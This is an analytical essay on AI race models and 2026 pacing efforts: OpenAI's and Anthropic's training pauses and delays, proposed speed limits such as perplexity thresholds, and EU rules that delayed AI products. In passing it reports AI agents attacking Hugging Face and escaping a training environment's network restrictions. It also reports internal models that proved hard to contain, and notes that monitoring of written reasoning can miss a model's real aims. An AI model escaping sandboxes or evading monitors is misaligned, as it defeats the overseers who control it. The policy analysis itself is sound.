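A lab's competitors see a new model when the lab releases it, and by then the lab may have used it for weeks. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a capability and deploying it. A company that breaks the agreement can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it gains, which equals the lag multiplied by 1 − g. Anthropic had a version of Claude Fable 5.2 at least 47 days before the public did. If g is one half, meaning safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, a lag of that length would allow a secret lead of more than three weeks of full-speed work.

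If the danger is low, the companies can't sustain pacing however short the lag is, and if it is high, they can sustain it regardless of the lag. In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough.

This is a problem for policies that delay releases but not development. A 30-day government review extends the time that competitors cannot see what a lab has built, unless the reviewers tell them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could commit to revealing internal progress earlier, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. METR's assessment of Anthropic fell short of this because Anthropic redacted evidence that a competitor would have wanted to see when deciding whether to keep pacing.

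The model may understate the danger of the lag because it assumes that a hidden capability can do no harm until the company releases it. Anthropic, however, considers internal use the more likely source of some catastrophes.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information raises the danger. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's model, but companies can use information differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so it can use what it knows only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's companies interact repeatedly, so each can respond when a rival cheats.

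Even then, more transparency does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that cannot start again once they stop, and neither is sure that the other will ever stop. If each is very slow to detect that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. If detection is somewhat faster, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped rather than stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. An evaluator who reports twice a year might therefore help less than the argument for transparency suggests.

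### An experiment with 338 people

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other person. In every round, both chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

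Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Contrary to two predictions the researchers had registered in advance, raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent did not make people more careful, and people's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Its choices differed from those of each other group by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect that was barely statistically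 significant.

The clearest pattern was that participants tended to copy their opponents. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to turn an even chance into 70 per cent. In a fuller analysis, the figure was 1.8 for participants who had just played Safe themselves. The preregistered method, which also allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, gives only 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The copying is probably real, but its size depends a lot on the method.

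The evidence that "falling behind" leads to unsafe choices, as the paper's title suggests, is weaker than the evidence that participants followed a reckless rival. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

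The game also rewards a narrow lead far more than most markets do. In a nine-round race, the expected length, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that player's chance of a setback would be under 7 per cent. Some unsafe play is therefore unsurprising under these rules.

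The setback also hit only the winner, so the experiment cannot test whether people ignore harm to others, which is central to Gan's account. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how much competition speeds people up. The participants, whose average age was 28, were playing for a few pounds and had no board, regulator or reputation to consider.

### From research speed to release dates

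Gan's main result depends less on his assumptions than his numbers do. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent, though the question was broader and did not assume a full-speed takeoff. If the danger is below about 12 per cent, Gan cannot make his racing labs settle on a research share of 50 per cent, however weak he makes the contest, because their impatience and the damage they don't count are enough to push the share higher.

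The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The models are more dangerous in each month of a short takeoff, so slowing down means more exposure and the value of a month falls. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as before, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95 per cent of their computing into research. On this account, a shorter takeoff makes restraint harder to get.

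That 95 per cent leaves no computing for customers, which is a larger gap in Gan's model. The model's labs get no income from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose nothing by turning them away, but real labs would lose income. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing to serve everyone. A lab with investors to satisfy cannot put all its chips into research, so Gan probably overstates how fast four or five labs would race.

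He also leaves out what users gain from better models, which would favour going faster, and what people outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe, which would favour going slower. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) includes buyers' gains but not catastrophes, and concludes that developers invest too little in new models. Neither paper establishes what speed would be best for everyone.

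Most of these race models are about how fast companies develop AI, but release dates can change even when the speed of development doesn't. A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on Artificial Analysis' index. Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds no public evidence of it. If the commentators are right, competition could bring a launch forward by weeks without speeding up research.

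A few race models begin after the AI has been developed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines the release of a finished AI model's weights. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a lab chooses how long defenders may use a new AI model before attackers get it, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. The lab weighs the benefit to defenders against a fixed cost for each round of delay, so a higher cost makes a long head start less attractive.

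Rivals are likely to raise that cost, and Zhang and colleagues' sales data suggest how much. They tracked models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. After its first month, a leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and it had about 4 per cent of that share left after a year. Newer models from other companies took roughly four fifths of what it lost. The market was growing so fast that a typical model's income in dollars hardly fell. The data also exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. But if a lab that sells to programmers released a successor three months late, its existing model's market share would roughly halve during the delay.

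## Pauses and proposed speed limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

Falling behind hurts AI companies, yet OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Both companies asked for rules that would slow their competitors too.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, after it has learned to predict text in pretraining.

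OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause. The company's models had attacked Hugging Face earlier in the summer, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored these uses one by one, giving priority to safety research. Many were still on hold on 18 August, as was its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs continued, partly to find out how the models behaved, and OpenAI did not mention any halt to pretraining.

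OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from one another, and to extend its monitoring. The new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. Some of this monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is really trying to do.

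OpenAI's safety monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI says it will not pass this lasting cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

By 11 September, customers were using GPT-6 Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

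### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions of a closed training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running throughout. OpenAI also kept launching products, including dots on 29 September.

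OpenAI abandoned the training run, even though it considered this escape less serious than the earlier attack and its monitoring had raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The run already penalised escape attempts, so the company planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

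Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Eleven days is short compared with the months that usually separate leading models, but OpenAI also lost the computing power it had spent on the abandoned run.

Some of the changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company ran frontier training without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also required a review before staff could start using a new model, and another before release. Unlike the pauses, which affected only the work under way at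 the time, such reviews can delay every future model.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic had started to slow some work by late September, moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and pausing non-essential training, 北京商报 reported. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, and would wait longer if its preparations were not good enough by then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment.

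January is when training starts, so customers will get the model later than that. Anthropic's research continued, and its existing models stayed on sale.

No incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut raised a record $81 billion. It therefore had the investors' money before the announcement, but shareholders could now sell if they disliked the decision.

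Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might become longer, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

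Separately, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, having already moved dozens in the preceding months. Several were among its most senior capability researchers, so the reassignments may slow the company more than the six-week delay does.

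Amodei thinks six weeks is "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The group's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

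Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is comparing the delay with his company's lead, while Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, so a run that starts in January may produce a better model than one started in November would have. The delay could then reduce Anthropic's sales without slowing its research much.

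### From an employees' letter to a proposed law

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed an open letter about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not propose a particular speed.

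Amodei's September plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was more specific. It gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he said AI's growing ability to help build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, although the attack on Hugging Face had done little damage, he feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

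He thought earlier calls for a pause were pointless, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about how later models might go wrong. He thinks current models show so many of the relevant problems that "an extra year or two" of research could greatly reduce the risk.

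His plan has three steps:

1. Frontier labs give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

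Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. If these evaluators can see training as it happens, they can check whether a lab is keeping a promise to slow down, which outsiders cannot tell from its release dates.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such evaluators track how much of a lab's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the lab's AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power. The company published its own figures but said it would expect them to change if the labs coordinated on pacing.

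In his November essay, Amodei proposed a US law that would require labs to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its training, internal use or release, following a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This would be very different from what happened in June, when the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline by letter.

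The law Amodei proposes would also make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait. The lab could sell the model during that time, whereas the government's 30-day review mainly delays public release.

The word "significantly" may be a loophole. A lab that improves its models in small steps could argue that none is significantly more capable than the last. The agency would need to measure each new model against the one that researchers were using when the previous waiting period ended.

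Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout this period, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a short wait repeated for every model slows progress more than one six-week delay.

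### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits on how capable a model may become, and promise not to cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He wanted to base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which could make capability grow faster than monitoring improves, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

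Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

average loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all tokens

perplexity = e^(average loss)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2, so a lower number means a better model. Two labs' results are comparable only if they use the same test text and the comparison accounts for differences in how their models split text into tokens.

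On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed those of people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

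On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with his own company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss, from which researchers calculate perplexity, an excellent research tool, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he sees three problems with using it as a limit:

- It depends only on pretraining, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable.
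- Labs could easily game it. For example, a lab might leave text similar to the test out of its training data, so that the model scored worse than its real ability.
- Labs would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where they could improve a model without changing its score.

The third objection is particularly serious because reinforcement learning was the stage that OpenAI paused in August. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have covered that work and might have encouraged more of it. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover reinforcement learning, but the labs have not agreed on any.

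An alternative is to limit how much computing power a lab may use for AI research, which Lifland prefers to limits that depend on a model's capabilities. Computing power is easier to measure than safety. But a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A fixed limit on computing power would become looser each time researchers found a more efficient method, so a regulator would have to keep lowering it. Tenobrus also has doubts about whether perplexity is quite the right measure.

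Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores would help competitors see where the company stood. Within two weeks, Anthropic had published its own scores. Rivals sometimes follow an example of openness, though here both companies only published measurements and did not accept any limits.

### Too little, too self-serving or too slow

The AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's November essay but thinks it falls far short. Lifland expects that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race no matter what the United States offered, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

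Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes careful labs can build it safely. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports export controls to preserve it.

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, about two to ten months behind the best closed ones. American labs may have a longer lead with their unreleased models, but even ten months is less than the "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. Unless export controls lengthen the lead considerably, the United States would need China to cooperate for his plan as well as for Lifland's. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is short enough for American labs to adopt without China's cooperation.

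Other critics suspect that the labs are acting out of self-interest. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints that followed the July letter. Some people saw the letter as virtue signalling or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules in their own favour. Others asked why people who build AI needed the US government to stop work they could stop themselves.

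Anthropic and OpenAI could benefit from the rules they propose. A company with one of the two best models would benefit if a limit kept others from catching up, and large companies can more easily afford compulsory testing. Critics had another reason for suspicion in September, when Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs just as OpenAI was running short of computing power for its customers. A lab in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use some of its training chips to serve customers.

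The labs also did some things that self-interest doesn't explain. OpenAI threw away a training run, and Anthropic moved senior researchers away from the work that earns its money. There is also a reasonable case against stopping alone, since race models suggest that one lab's restraint removes only part of the danger but most of that lab's chance of winning. Anthropic made a similar argument in February when it abandoned its pledge to pause alone, although it has since delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

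Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will start a "race to the top" among labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence in order to do this, which encourages others to do the same, and that even its safety practices are "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law and agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter rules and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause carelessly.

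Some people oppose any slowdown. Critics of the July letter called it naive about China, an objection the Pentagon shares. That objection is much weaker against a two-week or even a 90-day wait than against a slowdown of several years, because most estimates of the American lead are longer than 90 days.

Delay also harms people waiting for the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a slowdown of a year or two would mean that some patients die before a cure arrives, as his father did. He accepts this because he thinks progress would still be fast and a catastrophe would be much worse. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably disagree.

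### Withheld from the public, used by the lab

A lab can withhold a model from the public without slowing its own use of it. According to METR's dates, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 at least 47 days before the public did. Under the new 14-day rule, Anthropic could still have used the model to improve its successors for at least 33 of those days.

The same number of days makes a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. At the average rate since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 1.8 points in 47 days. At the rate between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, it rises by about 3.5 points. By METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, 47 days now bring about as much progress on well-specified tasks as three months did before.

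The gap may already be wider for newer models. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

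OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's pause on general releases can widen the gap between its researchers' access and its customers', because it restricts customers until the misuse filters improve but lets researchers use a new model after two weeks.

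In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to keep growing. He argues that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a lab build its next one, such as designing misuse filters, securing cloud partners' systems and training the model to make slides. New models that replace more workers could also provoke a public or government backlash, which a lab could avoid by using them only internally. He also thinks the leading lab will expect to earn far more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling its current model.

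That last point depends on how long investors will wait. A lab that stopped selling its best models would soon lose customers to competitors, and Anthropic and OpenAI still need revenue to pay for computing power. For now, this is a strong reason to keep releasing models, but it would weaken if one lab got so far ahead that it could keep its customers with its second-best model.

### A 90-day public trial

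Patel would add a condition to Amodei's waiting period. No lab could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using the current model for at least 90 days. He thinks users would discover alignment problems that the lab had missed, and that the public and governments would see how capable AI had become. Competitors would also know more about the leader's position, which could make the race less intense.

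The table compares the three rules for a significantly more capable model, counting from the day the lab finishes training it. It assumes that preparing a release takes 47 days.

| Rule | Model released on day 47 | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | Can help build its successor from day 14 | From day 14 |
| Amodei's proposed law | From day 60 to 90 | From day 60 to 90 |
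| Patel's amendment | From day 137 | Never |

Only Patel's rule connects internal research to public release. Under it, a lab that kept a model secret could not use that model to make better ones.

One objection is that labs would release dangerous models to start the 90 days. Patel replies that a lab could take as long as it needed to prepare its safeguards, and wouldn't have to release every model. The public could get a version with stronger filters, as with Fable and Mythos. The released model could also refuse to help with frontier AI research, so foreign competitors couldn't use it for this while American labs waited.

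He also thinks the objection is self-defeating, because a lab that cannot trust its monitoring to stop a stranger from using a model to make a biological weapon should not trust that monitoring to notice the model sabotaging its successor. He compares such a lab to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. He thinks that before letting a model build the next one, a lab must solve every problem it would have to solve before a public release.

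This argument is convincing for models that pursue their own aims, but much less so for misuse. A perfectly obedient model might be safe for a lab's researchers to use but dangerous when released to millions of people, a few of whom want to make a biological weapon. The lab would need good filters before releasing the model but not before using it in research, so the problems to solve before release are not simply a subset of those to solve before research. Anthropic's release pause is about this kind of misuse. Under Patel's rule, the company could not use the affected models to build their successors until it had improved its filters, released the models and waited another 90 days.

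The rule would also put pressure on the people who decide when filters are good enough. Each day of extra testing before release would delay the lab's next model by a day, and OpenAI has a history of making safety tests fit a launch date. A lab in a race would therefore find it harder to use the extra time Patel allows. Rivals could also learn from a released model's answers, even if it refused to discuss AI research.

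An independent check before release would remove much of this danger. Amodei's proposed law would already require outside testing and let the government block a model, so a lab could not start the 90 days by releasing a model the testers had rejected. Without these safeguards, Patel's rule could make internal research safer but releases riskier.

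## European law and the dates of AI products

The law that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would let the US government block a model's release under a defined procedure. European regulators have been changing the dates of AI products since 2023, mostly under privacy rules older than ChatGPT. The European Union also has a law written for AI, the AI Act, but legislators postponed its main duties for risky systems. The amendment that postponed them took effect six days before the first of those duties were due.

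### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Garante was also worried about OpenAI's legal basis for using the data, its privacy notices and the lack of an age check. ChatGPT can't work without processing what users type, so OpenAI closed it in Italy. Anthropic later responded similarly to a US order about foreigners by switching off Fable for everyone.

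The Garante set its conditions on 11 April and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April after an absence of about four weeks. OpenAI had published more about its training data, given EU users a form for objecting to its use of their data, and added an age check at sign-up, as Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. European users could also stop the company from training on their conversations. OpenAI was still revising its privacy notice the day before the ban ended, according to *At the speed of AI* (2023), an account by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

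Some of these protections were weak. The age check for existing users only asked them to confirm that they were over 13 and, if they were minors, had a parent's consent. The Next Web (2023) reported that OpenAI said it was "technically impossible" to correct false information about a person and offered to delete the information instead. The Garante still wanted real age verification and a campaign to tell Italians about their rights.

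The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried out the campaign, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for this and other violations. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become responsible for OpenAI before the Garante reached its decision. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante won quick concessions while ChatGPT was offline but had much less success after the service returned.

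### Later launches in Europe

Google left the EU out when it opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to about 180 countries on 10 May 2023. In mid-June it told the Irish regulator that it would launch in the EU that week. The regulator said it had not yet seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks, and Google postponed the launch until 13 July. Since Google had planned to launch in mid-June, it is fairly clear that the regulator accounted for about four weeks of the nine-week gap. Google added privacy information and user controls, and promised the regulator a review after three months.

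Meta's case is harder to judge. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded the company to pause its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults. Meta said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe because it would be second-rate without local data. Meta AI had reached more than a dozen countries outside the United States in April 2024, and it arrived in the EU eleven months later, on 20 March 2025, as a text-only chatbot.

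Meta resumed the training in May 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). By then it had written clearer notices, made it easier to object and added steps to remove identifying details from the data. Meta had called this training necessary, but it released the assistant two months before the training resumed. The regulator's intervention gave Meta a reason to hold the product back, but Meta could have launched the text-only version sooner.

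Apple released a feature that translates conversations through its AirPods in September 2025, but EU users had to wait until December. Apple said it needed extra engineering work to comply with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open some features to rivals. It was also campaigning for the law's repeal, so its explanation deserves some caution. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the block was still in force in March 2026.

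| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Throughout | Absent from Italy until 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Google's Bard | 10 May 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 9 weeks |
| Meta AI | 18 April 2024 | 20 March 2025 | 11 months |
| Apple's AirPods translation | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | January 2025 | Still blocked in Italy in March 2026 | More than 13 months |

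These delays were all regional. Google released Bard in India and in Brazil's neighbours while it was still talking to the Irish regulator, and none of the companies is known to have slowed its research. Italy's DeepSeek ban is also incomplete, because an Italian company can download the weights of R1 and run the model itself.

### Sixteen more months for high-risk systems

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties are for "high-risk" systems, which include stand-alone programs used in fields such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to manage its risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight, make sure it is accurate and robust, and monitor it after the sale.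 The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

Companies were waiting for technical standards that would turn these general duties into specific tests. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, asked two standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

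In June 2025 Poland proposed delaying the AI Act's rules wherever standards were missing, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*. Czechia wanted a two-year delay for everything not yet in force. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, replied, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks", according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. A month later the chief executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The companies included Siemens, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, a French developer of AI models. Their request also covered the rules for general-purpose models, which would have applied to Mistral.

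Consumer and digital rights groups opposed any delay. The Commission at first declined to offer a general grace period, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed one for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other help were ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems or August 2028 for products.

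Governments and the Parliament preferred fixed dates and chose the latest ones the Commission had suggested. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but nobody has to comply sooner if the standards are ready early.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
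| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Left cast 31 of the votes against, while most conservative and far-right members abstained, as HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records. The ban in the last row was new, and it does put a condition on release. A developer may not sell an image generator in the EU without adequate safeguards if people can foreseeably use it to make such images.

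### Who was responsible for the delay

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the Act's postponement to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce it. Member governments were supposed to set up those authorities, so the EU delayed the law partly because its own members were unprepared. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, had warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause led governments to put off appointing the authorities, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

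Forty organisations objected in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several of them argue that powerful companies can now treat the time between a law's adoption and its start as a second chance to weaken it. The companies asked for a two-year delay and got sixteen months, which supports this worry. But the standards were missing, and guessing what regulators wanted would have been expensive for a small company. Firmer deadlines for the standards bodies and the governments might have helped more than keeping or moving the date.

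The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The new dates may encourage earlier launches. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that system without complying unless it significantly changes the design. The maker of a hiring tool that would be ready in January 2028 therefore has a reason to finish it by November 2027. The advantage is smaller for software that needs frequent redesign, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

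### Frontier models in Europe

The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Gemini. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to document each new model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission, test for severe risks and reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking the rules until August 2026.

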